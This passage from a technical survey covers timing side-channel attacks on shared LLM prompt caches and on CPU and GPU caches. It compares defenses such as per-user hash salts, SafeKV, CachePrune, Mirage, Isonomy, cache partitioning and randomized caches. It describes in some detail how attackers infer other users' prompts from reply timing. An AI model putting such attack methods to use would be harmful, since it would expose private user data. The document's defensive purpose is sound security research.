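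An attacker might also look for cache hits indirectly, by timing unrelated requests that wait behind the one with the hit. Sun and Xiao tested this idea on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services by sending either a very long prompt or a short one, then trying to tell which it was from the timing of another request sent just afterward. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (certainty), timing the second request gave an advantage of at most 0.037, compared with 0.79 to 0.997 for timing the prompt itself. An attacker on these services would therefore probably have to send guesses at the cached prompt and time those requests directly.

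### When other traffic hides the signal

Most of the successful attacks ran on quiet test servers. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured how well the timing signal survives on a busy server. The main test used vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA GB10, a small desktop system that was also serving real users. Abu Bakar then added simulated clients that sent requests continuously.

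The measure of the signal was Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average cached and uncached times divided by their typical spread. The last column shows how often the cached request in a pair was faster, which would be 50% if the cache made no difference:

| Simulated clients | Cohen's *d* | Cached request faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 79.0% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 63.3% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 61.0% |
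| 8 | 0.08 | 58.7% |

Most of the loss came with the first two clients, and further declines were too small to distinguish from chance. On a separate system with two GPUs, *d* fell from 3.42 to 0.51, so some signal remained. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive.

Repeating the measurement would recover some accuracy. If the measurements are independent, a majority vote over nine pairs would be right about 80% of the time with two simulated clients, compared with 98% without them. But at 80% per token, an attacker would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 1% of the time.

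Abu Bakar doesn't claim that heavy traffic makes a server safe. The tests used prompts of at most 4,096 tokens, and longer matches save more time, so their timing differences are harder for other traffic to mask. Gu and colleagues detected 5,000-token matches on commercial services while other customers were using them. Heavy traffic should therefore do more to stop an attacker from recovering a prompt word by word than from checking whether someone has uploaded a particular long document.

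## Defenses for shared prompt caches

A service can stop timing attacks on its prompt cache by giving each user a separate cache. An attacker's guess then never matches another user's cached text, so the reply doesn't come back early. But the service has to process the same text again for each user, even if it's a public document or an app's standard instructions.

How much separate caches slow replies depends on whether users mostly repeat their own prompts or each other's. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of reuse in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. In a set of multi-turn chats, the reuse rate was 31.5% within a user's own requests and 9.5% between users. In a collection of prompts for many different tasks, it was 0% within a user's requests and 63.1% between users. On their test workloads, separate caches increased the time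 to the first token of a reply by 2.3–8.9% for Llama-2-13B and 8.3–38.9% for Llama-2-70B.

### A different key for each user

Users can have separate caches without separate memory. vLLM looks up each block of a prompt by its hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. KVGov, the defense in *Governing the KV Cache*, adds a secret value *s*, called a salt, to the first hash:

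*h*₀ = *H*(*s*, block 0), then *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*)

When a request arrives, the server identifies the user and computes a salt from the user's ID and a secret key. It then hashes the prompt's blocks, including the salt in the first hash, and looks for matches in the cache. Each hash depends on the one before, so the salt changes all of them. Two users who send the same prompt get different hashes, and neither can reuse the other's cached data.

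When the hash for each user's cached blocks includes a secret, another user's request can match those blocks only if the attacker learns the secret or two different inputs produce the same hash. Such a collision is practically impossible. This defense works only for caches that look up exact text. A semantic cache matches prompts by meaning, so it needs a separate index for each user.

*Governing the KV Cache* calls the keyed salt "the necessary and sufficient component" of the defense, based on 1,000 simulated trials. The salt alone cut the success rates of PromptPeek and InputSnatch from 100% to 0%. Random delays nearly stopped PromptPeek but had no effect on InputSnatch. Clearing the cache between sessions left success rates of 19.5% and 9.8%.

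The paper acknowledges that the 100% and 0% figures follow from how the simulation works, so the evidence is the argument about hashes, which shows that the salt is sufficient. Calling the salt necessary is too strong, because the simulation shows only that KVGov's other components weren't enough by themselves, and physically separate caches would also work.

Computing the salt adds about a microsecond per request. The larger drawback is the lost sharing, which the paper didn't measure. It proposes recovering most of the sharing by adding the salt where a user's own text begins instead of at the start of the prompt. For a 2,000-token shared introduction and 119 private tokens, the estimated time to the first token is 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 with everything cached and 149.6 with nothing cached. That keeps 93% of the time saved by full caching, but the estimate is an extrapolation,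 and vLLM can currently add a salt only at the start. An attacker could still find out which shared introduction someone had used.

### Sharing only text that seems harmless

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, starts with separate caches and then shares the blocks that seem safe. When a request creates a new block, SafeKV marks it as private and records who created it, without delaying the reply for further checks.

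In the background, a set of text patterns detects data such as email addresses and ID numbers, and a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, checks for what the patterns miss. If the small model's result is uncertain, the large model that answered the request decides, using the recent conversation as context. Other users can reuse a cache block only after it passes these checks. Until then, their lookups stop at that block.

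Private text can therefore leak between users only if the detectors wrongly clear it. Chu and colleagues give the probability as

*P*(leak) = *α*₁ × *α*₂ × *α*₃

where each *α* is the share of private blocks reaching that stage that the stage misses. This makes the third check look more helpful than it is. The large model sees only the cases where the small one was unsure, so it can't correct a confident mistake. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where context mattered. A strong large model raised the accuracy on those prompts to above 90%.

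In simulated attacks on SafeKV, the attacker failed to tell private hits from misses in more than 94% of attempts, on average. SafeKV also monitors for suspicious reuse and can make a block private again, but the paper gives two opposite rules for this, one flagging many different users per hit and the other flagging few. Under either rule, detection may come too late if the attacker needs only one answer.

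SafeKV's throughput was up to 2.66 times that of separate caches. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that SafeKV was about as fast as full sharing on public prompts. Their attacks succeeded up to 2% of the time, when SafeKV's detector mistook private text for public.

In an ordinary prompt cache, one private word prevents other users from reusing anything after it. *CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out only the private words and shares much of the text around them. After each reply, a detector marks the sensitive tokens. CachePrune then searches the text between them for passages of at least 128 tokens whose KV data depends mostly on their own contents, and stores that data.

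When another user's request arrives, CachePrune looks for the stored passages anywhere in the prompt. It reuses their data but recomputes the quarter of their tokens that depended most on the original context. The model then processes the rest of the prompt as usual.

The defense guarantees that other users never get a cache hit on a marked token. An attacker with unlimited guesses recovered none of these tokens directly, but guessed 2.2% of them exactly and another 6.4% approximately from the surrounding text. Direct recovery rose when the researchers made the detector miss some sensitive tokens.

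The guarantee also assumes that an attacker learns only whether the cache had a match. But the model computes the shared data after processing any private words earlier in the prompt, so traces of those words might affect another user's reply. Wu and colleagues didn't test for this.

They measured the speed with Mistral-7B on an NVIDIA H100:

| Test set | Data reused | First token with CachePrune | First token with no reuse |
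|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (QASPER) | 82.9% | 273 ms | 797 ms |
| Stories (NarrativeQA) | 56.5% | 705 ms | 1,675 ms |
| Meetings (QMSum) | 94.6% | 342 ms | 1,554 ms |

These conditions favored reuse because the researchers first sent a near copy of each prompt with only the sensitive words changed. The baseline reused nothing, not even a user's own text, so the results don't show how much faster CachePrune would be than a separate cache for each user. The researchers also didn't compare the protected version with full sharing. The paper's throughput figures are the inverse of these waiting times, so they add no evidence about performance on a busy server. Answer quality fell slightly on the first two test sets.

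A stricter setting in CachePrune treats everything a user writes as private and shares only system prompts and retrieved documents. This can still reveal what someone asked about, even when the documents are public. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, tested a system that answered questions using passages from 48 Wikipedia articles. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question picked the right passage from four candidates 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half load.

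### Delaying suspicious replies

To reconstruct a long secret, an attacker has to try many different continuations of the same text. Yan and Zhang's defense, Mirage (unrelated to the MIRAGE processor cache), lets all users share the cache and slows replies only when someone seems to be guessing.

Suppose a request contains a patient's record followed by a question. The gateway, the software between users and the model, checks whether this user has sent the same question after that record before. If not, it adds one to the user's score for that record. The score gradually falls. The model processes the request as usual, with full use of the shared cache.

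If the score is above a limit, the gateway delays the reply. It uses recent cache misses to estimate the range of times a prompt of that length would take without the cache, and aims for the slow end. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst, which could reveal the delay.

While the delay is on, the timing of a single reply gives the attacker an advantage of at most *δ*, on the same scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). Yan and Zhang estimated *δ* at about 0.06 for one attack, using a classifier that had 20 measurements of each guess. A better classifier might find a larger difference.

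The default setting also lets the first new continuation through without delay. One undelayed guess is little help in finding a long secret, but it could be enough to check whether someone has uploaded a particular document. Each signed-in user has a separate score, so an attacker with ten accounts would get ten undelayed guesses. An operator can delay the first continuation too, but then every sensitive request has to wait. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the median time to the first token from 150 to 417 milliseconds. Even with the default setting, an honest user who quickly asks two different questions about the same record will trigger the delay.

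In tests on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Mirage cut the success rate of Early Bird from 92.4% to 0.2%, of InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and of OptiLeak from 68.8% to zero. Separate caches gave similar protection but raised the median time to the first token by 44–46% on public prompts, while Mirage stayed within 1.5% of full sharing. On a busy Llama 3 8B server, Mirage's throughput was about 1.6 times that of separate caches and roughly equal to that of full sharing.

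### Where the saved time goes

Delaying a reply hides how quickly the GPU processed that request, but the GPU still finishes early and starts the next request sooner. Sun and Xiao showed that an attacker can detect this. vLLM and SGLang process waiting requests in steps, each with a limited number of tokens. When a request on an idle server reused 1,024 cached tokens, all 16 requests queued behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore send a guessed prompt followed by ordinary requests, and time the ordinary ones to infer whether the guess was cached.

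Against a hypothetical ideal defense that made the guess itself look exactly like a miss, the attacker still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 from a single guess on both vLLM and SGLang. On vLLM, the advantage stayed at 0.98 or higher for texts of at least 256 tokens while the server also handled recorded production traffic at up to half its capacity. Mirage was not tested, but it also lets the GPU move on early, so it should have the same weakness.

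Random delays help only if they are very long. On an idle server, Sun and Xiao had to add an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every reply to reduce the attacker's advantage to 0.1. Spreading requests over several servers helps more if the service ignores the cache when choosing a server. With four servers and a 1,024-token text, a single guess gave the attacker an advantage of only 0.02 to 0.11. But spreading requests this way also prevents honest users from reusing text cached on the other servers.

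They also proved a general limit. Suppose an attacker's advantage in detecting any cached text is at most *ε*. Then the average benefit that a user gets from a text cached by *k* other accounts is at most

*R* × *k* × *ε*

where *R* is the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. If waiting times range from 0 to 10 seconds, *ε* is 0.01 and three other accounts have sent the text, sharing can save the user at most 0.3 seconds on average. With no leakage at all, users gain nothing from each other's text, though the provider can still save computation.

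The attack requires a server where one user's work noticeably affects how long another user waits. Sun and Xiao didn't find this effect on the commercial services they tested, so hiding the timing of the request that hits the cache may be enough on those services.

### Isonomy

Sun and Xiao designed Isonomy for shared prompt caches. By default, it treats every request as private, even from other requests in the same account, but all requests can use the same cache. It is meant to release each reply when it would have been ready without anyone else's cached data.

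This is harder with several servers, because a gateway usually sends a request to the server that already has the matching data. Without the match, the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy therefore first chooses the server that the gateway would have picked without knowing about the match. The request can still run on the server with the match, but its release time depends on the queue at the server Isonomy chose. When the researchers left out this step in a test, their probes could detect cache hits.

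Isonomy has two ways to set the release time. The *prediction mode* calculates how long the request would have waited and run without the hit, then adds a small random delay. If the reply is ready at time *Y*, the predicted time is *B* and the random delay is *γ*, the gateway releases the first token at

*Z* = max(*Y*, *B* + *γ*)

With the settings tested, the attacker's advantage from a single guess is at most 0.01 if the software has estimated its prediction errors correctly and every cache hit is ready before the earliest possible release time.

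The *execution mode* adds a placeholder to the chosen server's queue for the work that a cache hit skips. The server fills the placeholder with work from other waiting requests where possible and with dummy tokens otherwise. The gateway releases the reply when the placeholder finishes. The attacker's advantage is at most the chance that the real reply finishes after the placeholder, plus any difference in timing between the placeholder and a real miss.

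In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on up to eight servers, the attacker's estimated advantage was at most 0.07 in either mode, compared with up to 0.98 under full sharing. The tests were less sensitive for the longest texts (16,384 tokens) and could have missed an advantage of about 0.2 there.

The claim of nearly full-sharing throughput applies to the prediction mode. On two fully loaded servers, throughput as a share of full sharing was:

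| Requests | Separate cache for each account | Isonomy, prediction mode |
|---|---|---|
| Users mostly repeat their own text | 94.5% | 98.4% |
| Many documents shared between accounts | 80.2% | 97.7% |
| Recorded conversations | No account labels | 98.4% |

Isonomy isolates every request and still outperforms separate caches for each account because the GPU skips the repeated work, but users don't get the faster replies that cache hits normally bring. On eight servers, the median time to first token for requests that hit the cache was 0.28 seconds longer than under full sharing. In estimates for a much larger cluster with more repeated text, the prediction mode kept only about 85% of full sharing's throughput.

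The execution mode was 1.07 to 1.26 times as fast as no reuse, but slower than separate caches for each account. It did much better when requests in the same conversation could share openly, and in one run it matched the throughput of full sharing. Allowing sharing within a conversation seems a sensible exception for most chatbots, since a user can already see the earlier messages.

Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because their speed depends on which experts the text activates. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, filling the placeholder with ordinary dummy tokens let the attacker detect cache hits with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87. Filling it with the request's own text, which activates the same experts, reduced the advantage to at most 0.034.

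The timing of later tokens can also reveal a cache hit. Isonomy protects against this only when separate servers process the prompts and generate the replies. The second server then receives the request when the gateway releases the first token, so finishing the prompt early doesn't let the reply start sooner. With the prediction mode, a classifier that used the timing of all the tokens found no clear sign of a hit.

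Isonomy doesn't cover servers that both process prompts and generate replies, which can leak cache hits through the timing of replies already in progress. In tests for *Where the Savings Go*, the next six tokens of these replies arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner when another request reused between 256 and 4,096 cached tokens. Usage reports and bills can also reveal a hit, because many services list cached tokens and charge less for them. Isonomy reports and bills a hidden hit as a miss.

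### Shared accounts and current settings

Sun and Xiao checked providers' documentation at the end of October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share cached prompts only within an account, which can be an organization, a workspace or a project. Fireworks also separates accounts, and lets customers restrict reuse further, down to a single request. Providers say they keep cached prompts for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

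The provider can't tell which person sent a prompt when several share an account, such as coworkers or an app's customers, so the app has to send a different key for each user. If the provider doesn't accept these keys, the app can start each user's prompts with a different long random string that only the app knows. Prompts from different users then differ from the first block, so users can't match each other's prompts but can still reuse their own earlier text.

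vLLM and SGLang share cached text between all requests by default, so people who run their own servers have to set up any separation themselves. Both accept a salt with each request, which operators can use to separate users, conversations or individual requests. The operator's own software should set the salt, because an attacker who could choose it might copy another user's.

Two other changes make some of the published attacks harder. vLLM 0.26 no longer allows one-token blocks, which Early Bird's word-by-word guessing relied on. SGLang 0.5.16 serves requests in order of arrival by default, so PromptPeek can no longer use the order of replies as its signal. Neither change replaces a salt, because an attacker who knows a standard form can still check with a single request whether someone else has recently sent it with a particular account number.

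## Hardware and operating-system defenses

A spy program running on the same machine as the model can watch the processor's caches even when users' prompt caches are separated. Operators can defend against this in the hardware or operating system by dividing the hardware between programs or restricting what a spy can measure. A single change of this kind can protect the tokenizer, the embedding table and the experts without retraining the model.

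### Dividing the cache

Each set in a cache has a fixed number of slots, called ways. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) divides the last-level cache's ways among programs. As *Effective Cache Apportioning for Performance Isolation Under Compiler Guidance* (2021) explains, the operator sorts programs into classes and gives each class a string of bits that marks the ways it may fill. In a cache with 16 ways, the model's class might get 1111111111110000 and all other programs 0000000000001111. A spy in the second class can fill only its own four ways, and the model's data can't push the spy's data out of them.

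Partitioning the last-level cache with Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) blocks ordinary Prime+Probe but not Flush+Reload, because CAT limits where a program can put data without limiting what it can read. *A Novel Scheduling Framework Leveraging Hardware Cache Partitioning for Cache-Side-Channel Elimination* (2017) points out that a program can still get a cache hit on a line in another program's partition, because Intel designed CAT for performance and wanted to keep the benefits of shared memory. Gao and colleagues say that CAT would stop both attacks, but that seems wrong if the spy shares the model file's pages.

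CAT also leaves some smaller gaps. *MI6* (2018) notes that programs in different partitions share the processor's records of which cache line to replace next, so one program's hits can affect what another observes. Attacks on the shared directory, which Zhao and colleagues targeted on Cloud Run, can also bypass CAT. The Linux kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* (2016) lists cache allocation for L2 and L3 but not for L1, where Weiss and colleagues spied on the detokenizer.

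Intel built Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) for its Xeon server processors, and consumer processors generally lack it, which is its main limitation on personal computers. CAT also supports few partitions. The 2017 paper's test machine supported four and newer machines supported 16, which is enough to separate a model from everything else but not dozens of customers from one another.

*Page coloring* divides the cache without special hardware. Part of a physical address determines the cache set, so by choosing which physical pages a program gets, the operating system also chooses which sets it can use. Pages that map to the same group of sets have the same color, and the number of colors is

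colors = sets × line size / page size

With 4 KiB pages, a cache with 2,048 sets and 64-byte lines has 32 page colors. If the operating system never gives the inference process and the attacker's process pages of the same color, neither process can evict the other's data from that cache.

Weiss and colleagues list page coloring among the defenses that could weaken their attack, but page coloring can't divide the L1 cache they used. An L1 cache with 64 sets has only one color because a single page covers every set.

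Page coloring divides main memory along with the cache. Reserving 8 of 32 colors for other programs would leave the model at most 12 GB on a 16 GB laptop. The operating system would also have to give up 2 MiB pages, since each one contains every color. Weiss and colleagues say consumer systems generally don't enable cache partitioning because support is limited and partitioning adds overhead.

None of these papers measured how much partitioning slows a language model. Partitioning might even speed up inference on a busy server, because competition for the cache probably caused part of the slowdown when Siavashi and colleagues ran a file compressor beside vLLM.

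### Caches with random placement

A randomized cache lets programs share all its space but makes it hard for an attacker to find addresses that compete with the model's for cache space. Gururaj Saileshwar, a researcher in this field, gives a history of these designs on the blog Computer Architecture Today.

CEASER, from 2018, encrypts each line's address and uses the result to choose a cache set. It changes the key regularly, so an attacker has to find addresses that compete for the same set before the next change. The best known search at the time took a number of reads proportional to *n*² for a cache with *n* lines. An 8 MB cache has 131,072 lines, so *n*² is about 17 billion. Within a year, researchers had found searches that took milliseconds, with the number of reads proportional only to *n*. To defend against them, CEASER would have had to change its mapping about 30 times as often.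 *New Attacks and Defenses for Randomized Caches* (2019) puts the slowdown from these more frequent changes at 20% on average and up to 50%.

ScatterCache and CEASER-S, both from 2019, give each address several possible places. In a 16-way ScatterCache, suppose one of the spy's addresses competes with the model's line in a single way. The new line has a 1 in 16 chance of going into that way, and the model's line has a 1 in 16 chance of being there, so the spy evicts it only once in 256 tries. But a spy with *m* such addresses succeeds with probability

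*P* = 1 − (255/256)^*m*

which reaches 90% at about 590 addresses. *Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (2020) showed that an attacker could find enough addresses before CEASER-S changed its mapping, and that ScatterCache was also vulnerable. The paper argues that designers can fix these flaws without slowing the caches further. Saileshwar is less optimistic about relying on frequent changes, because another study found that gradual changes can themselves leak information over time.

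In *MIRAGE*, Saileshwar and Qureshi (2021) tried to eliminate the competition for sets. Each line in a cache has a tag that records the address of its data. MIRAGE has spare tags, so one is almost always free for a new line. If the cache is full, MIRAGE evicts a line chosen at random from the whole cache, so an attacker can't learn anything about the new line's address from which line was evicted.

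MIRAGE still doesn't hide how much of the cache a program uses. Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues tested five designs in *Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* and claimed that occupancy can leak an AES key from MIRAGE. *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE*, whose authors include a MIRAGE designer, disputes this but accepts that randomized caches leak some information through occupancy unless they are also partitioned. Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *Addendum* (2025), where they call designing an efficient cache that resists both kinds of attack an open problem.

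The practical danger of cache-occupancy attacks is also uncertain. According to another Computer Architecture Today post, a well-known attack thought to identify websites through cache occupancy depended mainly on system interrupts.

### What random placement costs

In simulations, MIRAGE slowed programs by 0.8% and ScatterCache by 0.7%. Hardware tests give much higher figures. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built four designs into a complete processor on a reprogrammable chip. They ran SPEC, a standard set of programs, and GAP, a set of graph algorithms that use memory heavily. The table shows the loss in maximum speed:

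| Design | SPEC, first version | SPEC, after redesign | GAP, after redesign | Extra cache area after redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | Not redesigned | 7.1% (first version) | 1.2% (first version) |
| CEASER-S | 18.9% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% |
| SassCache | 11.5% | 6.8% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| MIRAGE | 34.9% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% |

SassCache adds partial partitioning to ScatterCache, so each program has less cache space and more misses. The other three designs were slowed much more by the extra time needed to compute each line's location than by misses. Adding three cycles to every access in an ordinary cache reproduced most of the loss in work done per cycle. The more complicated circuits also lowered the processor's maximum clock speed, an effect the earlier studies had overlooked.

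Wang and colleagues did not test a language model. A model running on a CPU reads its weights mostly in order, so prefetching might hide a few extra cycles of latency, but a lower clock speed would still slow its arithmetic.

None of these designs appears to have shipped in a commercial processor, so people who run models can't yet buy this protection. Wang and colleagues call the practical deployment of such designs "largely unexplored", and the two earlier hardware versions they cite both used a much simpler processor core.

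### Keeping other programs off the core

Turning off simultaneous multithreading (SMT) stops two programs from using the same core at once, which blocks L1 Prime+Probe. It would therefore stop the attack on the detokenizer. It has no effect on Flush+Reload, which works across cores. It might not stop the attack on Intel's matrix unit either, since the spy can use the unit after the model has finished.

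Weiss and colleagues say that disabling SMT reduces performance by 25% to 35%, and they call this mitigation unattractive for local models. They take the figure from a 2019 article on the hardware site TechSpot, published four years before llama.cpp existed, so it doesn't measure current inference software. The loss could be much smaller when a GPU does most of the arithmetic.

Many Intel laptops and desktops may not need the setting. Since the 12th generation, most Intel processors for these machines have combined fast cores, which support SMT, with smaller cores that don't. Weiss and colleagues' attack works only while the model software is on a fast core. They didn't test running the detokenizer on a smaller core, but this should block the attack with little loss of speed, because the detokenizer does little work.

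### Shared pages, timers and counters

Flush+Reload works only on shared memory pages, so the direct defense is to stop sharing them. Loading the model into private memory does this for the embedding table, unless the operating system merges identical pages (page deduplication). Linux merges pages only in memory that a program has marked for merging, so a private copy normally stays private. Virtual-machine software often marks memory this way, so operators who run virtual machines should check whether merging is enabled.

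Gao and colleagues measured the overhead of private copies in llama.cpp, but not the overhead of turning off merging. Neither change protects shared library code, which Weiss and colleagues used to time their measurements.

Most of these attacks rely on precise timers, but a spy can get around restrictions on them by using other clocks. *Timing Cache Accesses to Eliminate Side Channels in Shared Software* (2020) concludes that taking timers away from untrusted programs isn't enough, and cites substitutes with a precision of up to a microsecond. A slow hit and a fast miss can differ by only about 57 nanoseconds, so a microsecond clock would make it hard to identify a token from a single read. But a program can build a finer clock by running one thread that counts while another reads memory, and the Invalidate+Compare attack doesn't need a clock.

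Performance counters are easier to restrict because ordinary programs seldom need them. In Song and colleagues' tests on separate GPUs, the default policy already limited the counters to administrators. That policy would block the counter method Ding and colleagues used to measure expert load, but it didn't stop Song and colleagues, whose spy only timed its own reads.

### Dedicated machines

Renting a whole machine keeps other customers off the hardware, which eliminates every channel that requires an attacker to share it. This is easiest to justify for a large model that already fills a server. For a small model, partitions such as Multi-Instance GPU cost less but leave some resources shared.

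Song and colleagues recommend that operators who can't avoid sharing hardware at least put customers on separate memory controllers. They didn't measure the drawbacks, which include having fewer places to run each customer's work. They also suggest, but didn't test, using larger memory pages for the model's transfers so that the hardware translates fewer addresses.

A dedicated machine doesn't protect a model from other software the owner installs. A malicious editor plugin could attack the model on a private workstation just as it could on a laptop.

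### Detecting a spy program

Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe disturb the cache, so software might be able to detect them. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a monitoring program reads performance counters for events such as cache misses and mispredicted branches. A classifier trained on normal activity and known attacks flags suspicious patterns, and the monitor can then raise an alarm or stop the program responsible.

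Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on attacks against encryption, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates. Even a detector that is wrong only 0.1% of the time would raise about 86 false alarms a day if it checked once a second. Normal activity is also harder to define when a language model runs on a CPU, because reading gigabytes of weights causes many cache misses. Harmless programs, such as the file compressor in Siavashi and colleagues' test, can cause many more.

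A slowdown in the model isn't a reliable sign of an attack either. The channels that Ding and colleagues used slowed the model by less than 8%, which a user could easily mistake for the effect of ordinary load.

Some eavesdroppers leave even less to detect. Gao and colleagues' spy never sends the model a request, so it wouldn't appear in the model's logs, although its constant flushing might show up in the counters. A log could record the prompts that Weiss and colleagues' spy sends while it prepares, but the spy sends none while it eavesdrops. A probe that picks up radio emissions runs no code on the machine, so the counters can't reveal it.

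### Which defenses cover which channels

None of the defenses in the table stops a hostile host from using page faults to track memory accesses, because the host controls the machine's settings and can ignore or reverse the defenses. Renting a dedicated machine doesn't help if the provider is the attacker. Oblivious RAM can protect table lookups from a hostile host. The defenses in the table also don't stop attacks that time replies from a shared prompt cache, since the attacker only sends requests. The remedy for those attacks is a separate prompt cache for each user.

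For the other channels, "closed" means that the defense removes the signal when the operator sets it up correctly:

| Defense | Flush+Reload | Prime+Probe on L1 | Prime+Probe on the last level | Cache occupancy | Spying on a shared GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache Allocation Technology | Unaffected: programs can hit lines in other partitions | Unaffected: L1 isn't divided | Made harder: replacement records and the directory stay shared | Made harder: the directory stays shared | Unaffected: covers only CPU caches |
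| Page coloring | Unaffected: both programs still use the shared page | Unaffected: L1 has one color | Closed: programs use different sets | Closed: each program has a fixed share | Unaffected: covers only CPU memory |
| Randomized last-level cache | Made harder: only if each program gets its own copy of a shared line | Unaffected: L1 isn't randomized | Closed by MIRAGE, made harder by earlier designs: competing addresses are difficult to find | Unaffected in most designs: programs share the total space | Unaffected: covers only CPU caches |
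| SMT turned off | Unaffected: works between cores | Closed: programs can't use a core together | Unaffected: all cores share this level | Unaffected: all cores share this level | Unaffected: SMT is a CPU feature |
| Private model copy, no page merging | Closed for model data: no shared page (library code stays exposed) | Unaffected: needs no shared page | Unaffected: needs no shared page | Unaffected: needs no shared page | Unaffected: covers only CPU memory |
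| Restricted timers | Made harder: the spy needs another clock | Made harder: the spy needs another clock | Made harder: the spy needs another clock | Made harder: but long measurements tolerate a coarse clock | Made harder: but Invalidate+Compare needs no clock |
| Restricted performance counters | Unaffected: relies on timing | Unaffected: relies on timing | Unaffected: relies on timing | Unaffected: relies on timing | Made harder: the spy can't read expert load directly, but can still time its own work |
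| Dedicated machine, against other customers | Closed: no shared memory | Closed: no shared core | Closed: no shared cache | Closed: no shared cache | Closed: no shared GPU |
| Detection from CPU counters | Made harder: repeated flushing causes misses | Made harder: repeated filling causes misses | Made harder: repeated filling causes misses | Made harder: but many ordinary programs look similar | Unaffected: CPU counters don't cover GPU caches |
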